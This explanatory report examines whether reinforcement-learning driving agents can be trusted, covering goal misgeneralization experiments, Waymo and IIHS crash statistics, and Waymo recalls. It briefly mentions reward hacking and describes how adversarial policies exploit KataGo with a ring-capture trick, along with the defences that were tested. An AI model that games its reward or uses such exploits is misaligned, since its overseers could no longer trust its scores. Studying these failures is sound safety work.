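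In reward hacking, an agent gets a high score for bad behaviour, so a better reward function can correct the behaviour. In CoinRun, the reward function was already right, but the agent's score dropped once the coin moved. Until then, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, so no one could tell from the training results which one the agent had learned.

An agent may still learn the wrong goal when a few training levels distinguish it from the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why. If the return in every level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each level where the two goals call for different behaviour, and nothing elsewhere. Its average return is therefore at most α below the best possible, where α is the share of such levels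 in training. Training only finds a policy whose average return is within some margin ε of the best possible, so if α is no larger than ε, a policy with the wrong goal can count as fully trained.

In one set of experiments, a simulated mouse searched a maze for cheese that usually lay in one corner. Ordinary training produced mice that headed for the corner, even when the cheese was elsewhere, unless at least about 10% of the training levels had the cheese outside the corner. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, training with the cheese off the dish in about 1% of levels was enough to keep the mice from heading for the dish instead.

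Abdel Sadek and colleagues also chose training levels by regret, the difference between the best achievable return and the return the agent gets. Regret is high when the mouse runs to an empty corner, so the program selects more levels where that happens. In the corner maze, this prevented the error when only 1% of the original levels had moved cheese. But the program has to estimate the best achievable return, and in a more complex game, one version with poor estimates did worse than ordinary training.

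A driving policy could go wrong in a similar way. If pedestrians in its training data nearly always cross at marked crossings, it might learn to slow down for the markings rather than for the people. This example is hypothetical, and the experiments all used small games with one deliberate ambiguity. They show that an agent trained with a correct reward function can still learn the wrong goal, but we can't infer from them how often driving policies do.

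### Superhuman play with a beginner's weakness

KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its moves. Its training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

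The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Yet the attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then capturing the whole ring because KataGo doesn't respond to the threat in time. Human experts have learned the trick and used it without a computer's help.

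In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested several defences, each against newly trained attackers. KataGo's developers had already created one defence by adding ring positions to the program's training. For another, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the Go program trained against it.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's wins |
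|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences helped somewhat, as the program from the nine rounds could beat the earlier attackers it had trained against, and attackers won less often when it searched more. But the attacker that won 81% of games was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, which human players can deal with easily once they know about it. The attack that won 91% of games instead led KataGo to give away two stones.

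Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the design behind most language models. The new program was just short of superhuman, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, and it still lost to the ring attack. This ruled out the network design as the cause, and the researchers consider self-play a likely one. A program that plays only copies of itself may seldom encounter the positions it handles badly. The KataGo project officially released its first transformer models in July 2026 and describes them as stronger and more efficient than earlier ones, but past gains in average strength did not remove this weakness.

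The problem also occurs outside Go. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker removed some of the moves available to agents trained by self-play in poker and other games. Carefully chosen removals had a larger effect than random ones. Within one family of poker games, the effect was 2.2 times as large in a version with 50 states and 4.8 times as large in one with 5,531.

An attacker's 91% win rate can't be used to estimate how often a car will crash, because ordinary road users do not spend weeks of computing time looking for a car's weaknesses. But KataGo is an extreme example of an uneven agent. It plays excellently on average, yet in one situation it loses to a player whom amateurs can beat.

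### Training again can give a different policy

Training begins with random network weights and continues with random traffic and partly random actions. A number called the seed determines these random choices. Because the agent's early behaviour affects what data it collects, two runs that differ only in their seeds can end with different policies.

Small changes in the training method can also affect an agent's score. *NoRD* (2026) trained the same driving model with two versions of an RL algorithm, the standard GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Both compare each sampled path's score with the average for its scene, but only GRPO divides the difference by the spread of the scores. Suppose two paths in an easy scene score 0.90 and 0.92, while two in a hard scene score 0.2 and 1.0. With GRPO, the better path counts as +1 in both scenes. With Dr. GRPO, it counts as +0.01 in the easy scene and +0.4 in the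 hard one, so training concentrates on the hard scene. On NAVSIM, the model scored 77.18 with GRPO and 85.62 with Dr. GRPO. This gap comes from the choice of algorithm, not from the seed, but "post-trained with RL" would describe both models.

Test results are uncertain too. Chen and colleagues modified the Bench2Drive tests partly to reduce the variation between repeated runs. Suppose a team trains ten policies that would each complete 70% of routes in the long run. If the team tests each policy on 220 routes, the number in Bench2Drive, the best result will be about 75% on average, by chance. A team that publishes only its best run will therefore tend to overstate how good the policy is, unless it tests that policy again on new routes.

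Some faults recur across training runs. Langosco and colleagues found the same misdirected behaviour across several seeds, so retraining would not have fixed it, and agreement between the runs would not have shown that the policy was sound. Anyone judging a policy needs to test the specific network that will drive the car and also look for faults that the training method tends to produce.

### Humans fail too, and varied training helps

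Human drivers also fail in ways a driving test does not predict. Knox and colleagues use an estimate that drivers over the US alcohol limit have 37 times the usual crash risk, yet a drunk driver may hold the same licence as a sober one. Since we accept hidden weaknesses in people, it would be unreasonable to demand that a driving agent have none.

This is a good reason to compare an agent with human drivers instead of with a perfect one. But human weaknesses are more familiar. Drink, fatigue and distraction cause crashes, and we have laws and habits to limit them. One person's lapse also usually involves one car, whereas every car running the same policy shares its faults. If the policy responds wrongly to a certain layout of roadworks, the whole fleet may do so on the same day. However, one successful update can also correct the fault in every car.

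Evidence also suggests that more varied training narrows the gaps. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere in the level. Zhong and colleagues tested their retrained driving model on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of scenarios unlike those in its training, and its success rate rose from 55% to 63%. Practice in some difficult situations therefore helped in others too. GigaFlow scored far higher on CARLA routes than the smaller Tartu project, which is consistent with a benefit from scale, though the two projects also differed in other ways.

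The gains have limits. Zhong and colleagues' model still failed in more than a third of the unfamiliar scenarios. The Go programs were still easy to beat with new attacks, even after they became hard to beat with old ones. The original CoinRun levels varied in almost everything except the coin's position, the one variation the agent needed. The amount of training is therefore a weaker sign of competence than whether the training included the situations that expose a policy's faults. Designers can't list all of those situations in advance, so they also have to search for them, usually in simulation.

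## How many miles does it take to show that an agent is safe?

The most direct evidence of how safely an agent drives is its record on real roads. But serious crashes are rare even for human drivers, so a car can go a long way without one and still be more dangerous than the drivers it replaces. Companies also keep changing their software, and it is not obvious how well an old version's record applies to a new one.

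### Miles without a crash

Suppose a car has serious crashes at an average rate of r per mile, and the rate is the same on every mile. If we cut n miles into m short stretches, the chance of a crash on any one stretch is about rn/m. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − rn/m)ᵐ, which approaches e^(−rn) as the stretches get shorter:

P(no crash in n miles) = e^(−rn)

A car that crashes once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a crash and a 5% chance of completing three million. Three million clean miles are therefore good evidence that a car's rate is below one per million, because a car with that rate or a higher one would get such a record at most one time in 20. Statisticians call this 95% confidence. For other rates, we set e^(−rn) to 0.05 and solve for n:

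n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show that its rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same demonstration for injuries would take only 3.9 million miles, which those cars could drive in two months.

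The death rate has changed little since then. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, puts it at 1.10 for 2025. At that rate, showing that an agent is safe would take 272 million miles. The rate fell to 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, so the requirement rises to 294 million.

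A death during the test would lengthen the test but would not prove that the car was unsafe. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 4.7/r miles with one death and 6.3/r with two, or about 465 million and 617 million miles at the 2026 rate.

### Measuring a rate takes longer

A record with no crashes gives only an upper limit on the crash rate. Estimating the rate itself requires enough crashes for chance to average out. If a fleet has x crashes, the 95% interval extends about 1.96√x on either side of the count, or 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count. An estimate within 20% therefore needs (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate this precisely would take 8.8 billion miles if deaths occurred at the 2013 rate.

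Proving a modest improvement is harder still. If human drivers have a rate H and the car's true rate is λ, the distance needed is about

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

The 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly declaring the car safer at 5%. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A car with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet of 100. A car with 5% fewer would need 215 billion miles, mainly because the formula squares the difference between the two rates, so detecting a difference a quarter as large takes about 16 times as many miles.

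Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove by test driving that their cars were safe before release. That is still true for deaths and for small improvements in safety. But the formula also implies that a large reduction in a more common kind of crash should be detectable fairly quickly, and Waymo's fleet is now big enough for researchers to look for one.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

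By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles without a human driver, in five urban areas. The company compares its crash rates with human benchmarks, which are estimates of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same places. It counts every crash in which another vehicle, a person or an object made contact with a Waymo in traffic, regardless of fault.

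| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002–0.032) | 0.21 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 |

(The counts follow from the percentage reductions that Waymo publishes. The intervals apply Waymo's statistical method, the exact Poisson interval, to those counts.)

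Three serious crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the top of the interval is about 14 times the bottom. But even the top is less than a sixth of the benchmark, so if the benchmark is roughly right, chance can't explain the difference.

The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same 67 million miles, so having none is strong evidence of a lower crash rate. In Atlanta, they would have had about two in 8.6 million miles, and average drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. By the 3/r rule, the Atlanta record rules out only rates above 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human benchmark of 0.22.

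The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where 404 were expected, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, where 169 were expected. A car can do more to avoid hitting others than to avoid being hit from behind. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed analysis of the first 56.7 million miles, had found a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

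### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, involved a human driving the car or were not crashes, such as a parking-gate arm touching the roof. This left 736 usable reports.

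Most of the 736 crashes were described as very minor contact that human drivers would never mention to the police. The three researchers therefore read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. They accepted a classification if two of them agreed, and discussed the rest. They counted "maybe" as yes, which makes the driverless cars look worse. They classified only 159 of the crashes as ones a reasonable person would have reported, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver.

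Waymo drove 50 million driverless miles in that period, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding interstates and freeways, had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
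|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

Waymo appeared slightly worse than human drivers in only one city, Austin, where it had two crashes in 555,000 miles. That count is compatible with any rate from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, a range too wide to show whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its injury-crash rate there was 84% below its own benchmark.

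The study also suggests that Waymos seldom cause their crashes. They hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers, and the researchers thought a Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor in only ten of the 64 crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reached a similar conclusion from a later set of 78 crashes that were more serious. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers, and when a Waymo erred, it was usually by being too cautious.

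### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it says it has not driven far enough for one to be statistically meaningful. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving a driverless car in the reports through 2024. Human drivers in their data were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. (This is about twice the national death rate, partly because a fatal collision between two cars counts once for each car.) At that rate, average drivers would have a one-in-three chance of covering 50 million miles without a fatal crash, so the absence of fatal crashes in Waymo's record up to that point was weak evidence.

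Waymo's cars were later involved in crashes reported as fatal. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco killed a man when it hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, according to the website Humanoid Liability. In August 2026, after the period covered by Waymo's latest data, a vehicle in Dallas struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Waymo. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes the crash as fatal. Neither account blames the Waymo.

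At most three of the crashes that Waymo had classified by June 2026 were fatal, because its category of serious crashes includes deaths and contains three crashes. (Waymo leaves a crash out of this category when it can't get the police report in time.) At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance. They would have a 2% chance of having one or none and a 15% chance of having three or fewer. Whether Waymo has already shown that it reduces deaths therefore depends on how many of the three crashes were fatal, which it does not publish.

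### How fair is the human benchmark?

Every percentage above depends on the benchmark as well as on Waymo's crash rate. To calculate the benchmark, Waymo uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they drive the same number of miles in each, their average is four. But if a robotaxi does 90% of its driving downtown, the right benchmark is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6.

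NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo also divides the reported injury-crash rate by 0.68 to correct for them. We can apply the same correction to the human injury-crash rates that Teoh and colleagues calculated and compare the two.

| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, IIHS study | With the correction | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
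| Phoenix | 1.36 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.57 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.12 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 1.88 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction accounts for almost all of the difference between the two benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times as high as the corrected IIHS rate. The most likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland, whereas Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the streets its cars use. Waymo's current injury-crash rate in San Francisco is 90% lower than that of human drivers by Waymo's benchmark, and would be 64% lower by the corrected IIHS rate. Waymo's benchmark is probably the better match for where its cars drive, but unlike the IIHS rate, it depends on a statistical model.

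Gaps in crash reporting mostly make Waymo look worse in comparison with human drivers. Companies have to report minor contacts that human drivers often don't report, and Waymo doesn't correct the human benchmarks for serious-injury or airbag crashes for underreporting. Its correction for injury crashes overall is a national estimate, so it could be too large in some cities. But even without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, almost four times Waymo's rate.

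Another objection is that average human drivers are a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that crashing less often than humans does not make a car "safe", and they consider a comparison with attentive drivers equally legitimate. But the crash rate of attentive drivers can't be calculated directly, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

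A rough calculation suggests that the answer would not change for serious crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite figures linking drink, distraction and fatigue to 41%, 10% and 2.5% of fatal crashes. Suppose that the same shares apply to serious injuries, that the three factors never overlap, and that we remove all of those crashes from the human record but keep all the miles. The last two assumptions favour the human drivers. The benchmark then falls from 0.21 to about 0.10, which is still three times the upper end of Waymo's interval.

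Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury count. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed had nobody inside, which helps to explain why injury crashes fell by 81% while all crashes fell by 68%. But Waymo's airbag crashes have fallen by as much as its injury crashes, even though its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

None of these comparisons covers freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a separate result. *Autonomously Unsafe* (2026), a podcast from the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, reports that California has barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after several incidents, so its miles there may accumulate slowly. The cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, a limit that analysts raised in Quartz (2026). None of Waymo's current cities gets much snow, so its 271 million miles include no blizzards and can't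 show how the cars would cope with one.

Waymo's injury figures include crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, although the same podcast reports complaints that the company's statistics exclude them. The figures count seven injury crashes with pedestrians, against 93 expected, and nine with cyclists, against 65 expected. Waymo does leave both groups out of a separate chart about the force of collisions.

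Outsiders can check Waymo's crash reports more easily than its mileage. The company sends the reports to the federal government, which can investigate gaps, and anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. But the mileage figures come from Waymo alone, and even the IIHS study relied on them. Still, Waymo's crash rate in that study would be lower than the human rate unless the company had driven less than a third of the miles it claims.

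The problem is worse for other companies. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage. The IIHS researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, which has since stopped running driverless cars, and ten involving Amazon's Zoox, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that "the present data collection system isn't good enough" for monitoring a large expansion.

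### Old miles and new software

Waymo's record combines the miles of every software release it has used without a driver. Waymo argues that this is normal practice, since studies of automatic emergency braking also combine products from several manufacturers. It adds that splitting the miles would leave too few for each release. This is a good defence of using the record to measure how Waymo's service has affected road safety so far. But a passenger who gets into a car tonight needs to know how safe its current software is, and that software may not have been on the road last month.

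Judged only on its own miles, the new release would have to drive about 14 million miles (3/0.21) without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate of such crashes is below the benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. Waymo reports driving over 4 million miles a week, so the whole fleet would need about three and a half weeks. If the company first put the release on 5% of its cars, those cars would need well over a year.

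Passing this test would also be a modest achievement.

| True rate of serious crashes per million miles | Chance of 14.3 million miles without one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87% |
| 0.05 | 49% |
| 0.10 | 24% |
| 0.21 | 5% |

A release about five times as dangerous as Waymo's past software would get through a 14-million-mile test without a serious crash nearly half the time. To show that a release was no worse than the past average, Waymo would need about 270 million miles without a serious crash, which is as far as it has driven in its history. A release as dangerous as human drivers would cause about three serious crashes on public roads during the 14-million-mile test.

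More common crashes reveal a decline in safety sooner. At Waymo's past rate, 12 million miles would produce about eight injury crashes, and a release that doubled the rate would produce about 16, which is usually enough to detect the change. But other road users cause most of these crashes. If the car contributes to about one in six, as in the IIHS study, a release that makes twice as many of its own mistakes would raise the total by only 16%, and detecting that rise would take about 400 million miles.

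Developers can also look at events that are more frequent than crashes. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, studied 51 months of Waymo's road tests with safety drivers, during which the software changed repeatedly. They modelled the trend in disengagements, when the human took over, and found that such models could help to plan further testing. However, a fall in disengagements doesn't show how often the most dangerous mistakes occur.

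Waymo's record is somewhat reassuring about software updates. Its safety page, in an edition with data through December 2025, reported 544 fewer injury crashes than expected, a reduction of 82%. The June 2026 edition reports 841 fewer. By subtraction, Waymo had roughly 64 injury crashes in the first half of 2026, when human drivers would have had about 360, again a reduction of 82%. The releases used in those six months were therefore, taken together, about as safe as the earlier ones. This is evidence that Waymo's way of developing and checking software has worked consistently, though one bad release could go unnoticed in a six-month total if few cars ran it or Waymo soon replaced it.

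### Carrying confidence across a change

Ignoring everything known about the old software would waste evidence, but counting its miles as if the new release had driven them would assume that nothing got worse. Bayesian inference lets an assessor use the old evidence without making that assumption. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible crash rate before the test, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But nobody has evidence for the prior's exact shape, and a convenient choice can make the estimate more optimistic than the assessor intended.

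Conservative Bayesian inference, which Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop and others have developed, reduces that risk. The assessor makes only a few defensible statements about the crash rate. The method then finds the prior that fits those statements and gives the least favourable answer.

Suppose that the benchmark p is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. From the car's design and earlier checks, an assessor is 90% sure that its death rate is no more than a hundredth of that. They have no view about the other 10%. The least favourable prior puts all of that 10% just above the benchmark, because a car with a much higher rate would probably reveal itself by having a fatal crash. After n miles without a death, the probability that the car is safer than the benchmark is then at least

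0.9e^(−pn/100) / [0.9e^(−pn/100) + 0.1e^(−pn)]

An assessor who is initially 90% sure that the agent is safe becomes 95% sure after about 69 million miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the same figure, which is a quarter of the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But the whole saving comes from the assessor's initial confidence. An assessor who started at 50% would need about 273 million miles, almost exactly as many as without a prior. Engineers cannot check an RL policy line by line, so someone would have to explain the basis for the initial 90%.

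The same method can be used for an update or a new city. In Zhao and colleagues' example, version A has passed its 69-million-mile test, and the assessor is 80% confident that version B is at least as safe. Version B then needs about 170 million miles of its own. It needs more than A did because the assessor starts with less confidence in it. Roughly, being 95% sure of A and 80% sure that B is no worse gives 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% confidence in B, compared with the 90% the assessor had in A before its test. A's miles count in full only if the assessor is certain that B is at least as safe.

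*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies this reasoning to a change in driving conditions. In its numerical example, an assessor is 90% confident that a system will do no worse in a new, easier setting, where difficult scenarios make up 9% of the total instead of 14%. A thousand scenarios without a failure in the old setting are worth about 120 in the new one. A much longer record in the old setting would add little, because the benefit levels off. If a company instead moved from Phoenix to a city with snow and narrower streets, the assessor would have less reason to be 90% confident, and the old evidence would be worth less.

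All of these calculations require a number for how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse, and the old version's miles can't provide it. Engineers who correct one line in a hand-written program may be able to show that the car will behave as before in every other situation. Retraining with RL gives no such assurance, since the new policy may have different faults. The assessor must then compare the old and new policies directly in many situations, including rare ones that the fleet may not meet for months.

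## What failures appeared after deployment?

Crash rates leave out dangerous mistakes that happen not to cause a crash, such as driving past a school bus while children are getting off. In the United States, such mistakes become public mainly through recalls and federal investigations. Waymo had recalled its software six times by June 2026, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and it filed two more recalls in November.

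A recall is a formal notice to NHTSA that a vehicle has a safety defect. Waymo owns its cars and fixes such defects by updating the software itself, without taking the cars to a garage and sometimes before it files the notice.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and wait until the bus is ready to leave. In September 2025, some Waymos began to slow or stop for such a bus and then drive on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account. In the first known case, on 22 September, the car slowed to 5 mph and passed the bus while the stop arm was still out. By mid-November, Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

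Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a Waymo that was waiting for a school bus as an obstruction to the bus, and moved the car on when it should have kept waiting. The feature for keeping clear was older than the release but had not caused this behaviour before.

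Waymo did not know whether its cars were still competent after an update. A test before release could plausibly have shown this, because a stopped school bus is easy to simulate or to stage on a track. But the test would have had to continue until the bus pulled in its arm, because many of the faulty cars did stop and would have passed a test that ended when they stopped.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. It covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents the agency identified happened after the update (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*,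 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March.

The public version of NHTSA's notice hides the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the notice. Without the total, knowing that most incidents came after the update is little help in judging whether it worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, and the inquiry opened nearly a year after it. If there were 100 incidents and 60 came after the update, the monthly rate fell from 20 to about 5; if 90 did, the rate rose from 5 to about 8. Either way, some cars kept passing school buses after an update that Waymo had tested and considered successful. NHTSA has not yet determined whether the later incidents had the same cause.

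### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025, and within six months its cars were driving into lanes that road crews had closed. The spring dates below come from Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn dates come from two accounts of the next filing, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

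| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, Waymos drive past ramp-closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven Waymos drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software, and begins returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents involve closed lanes |
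| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three Waymos enter lanes behind cones |

In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, the software either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Twelve of the 13 spring incidents happened on two days, as one would expect when every car runs the same software.

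Waymo defended its cars by saying that they pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that rate, they would have passed through about 380,000 zones in the 38 days from the first incident to the last, or about 29,000 for each one they wrongly entered. But most of those zones were presumably on city streets. If only one in 100 was on a freeway, the cars went wrong in about one freeway zone in 290. Waymo has not published the real share. People needed to know where the cars did well, and an average over all construction zones could not show that.

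Testing before release could probably have revealed a fault that common. By the 3/r rule, a car that fails in one zone out of 290 has a 95% chance of failing at least once in about 900 varied zones. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo runs closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads before it expands. Those tests included either too few freeway closures or closures that were too much alike.

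The June update was meant to improve recognition of roadworks, give them a higher priority and slow the car when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also began tracking planned closures better and made more remote help available. These changes were not enough to prevent the incidents in October. The company has not said how many freeway miles its cars drove in either period, so outsiders can't calculate whether the rate of incidents per mile fell.

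It is unclear whether the update of 6 November worked, because sources disagree about when the last three entries happened. The filing dates them to 9 November, but Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dated them to 5 November. If the filing is right, the update failed within three days. Another Waymo tried to get past highway police who were deliberately slowing the traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

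On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV's statement, which called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every city and recalled all 4,488 cars, but it does not yet have a final remedy.

Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incidents, but 11 is too few to show that the risk is low. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 11 entries. Road crews work on foot in these lanes, so a collision could injure them.

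### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, and drove into it. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might do this on any faster road, and recalled 3,791 of them.

The car had detected the hazard, so better sensors would not have solved the problem. Waymo did not know how its software would respond to the hazard. Engineers could have tested this before release by marking a lane as flooded in a simulator and checking whether the car stopped. This test doesn't require recreating the reflections and uncertain depth of real floodwater, which would be harder.

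Waymo first responded by shrinking the operational design domain, changing its maps and using weather controls to keep cars away from fast roads when they might flood. This can work without changing the policy, but only if the company knows in time where the water will be. A month later, floodwater caught several Waymos in Atlanta, and one needed recovery. The company then suspended its service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas, as SFist (2026) reported. When it filed the recall in May, it was still working on a permanent fix.

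### Was reinforcement learning at fault?

The public record doesn't show whether a component trained with RL caused any of these failures. The recall reports describe what the cars did and sometimes identify the function that went wrong. In the school bus failures, it was the function that predicts other road users' behaviour, but the report doesn't describe how Waymo trained it.

Some of the failures described could have come from a badly weighted reward function. For example, a car might have learned to avoid one hazard by driving into a closed lane because its reward function penalised the hazard heavily and the closed lane hardly at all. But engineers can also write bad priorities by hand, and a model can learn them by imitation. The cause would affect how far to trust a repair, since retraining a policy can introduce faults elsewhere.

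The other November recall is just as hard to attribute. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo obeyed a police officer's hand signals at an intersection, then was in a collision after something blocked its view of the officer. Perhaps the software lost track of the instruction once it could no longer see the officer. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, too recently to judge the result.

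### The Cruise crash

The best-known robotaxi failure involved Cruise, which General Motors owned. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. The software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, after which the car was supposed to move out of traffic.

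Any driver might have failed to avoid the first impact. The dragging was a separate failure that came from a safety manoeuvre, the low-risk stop a Level 4 car must make when something goes wrong. Cruise did not know that this manoeuvre could make an injury worse.

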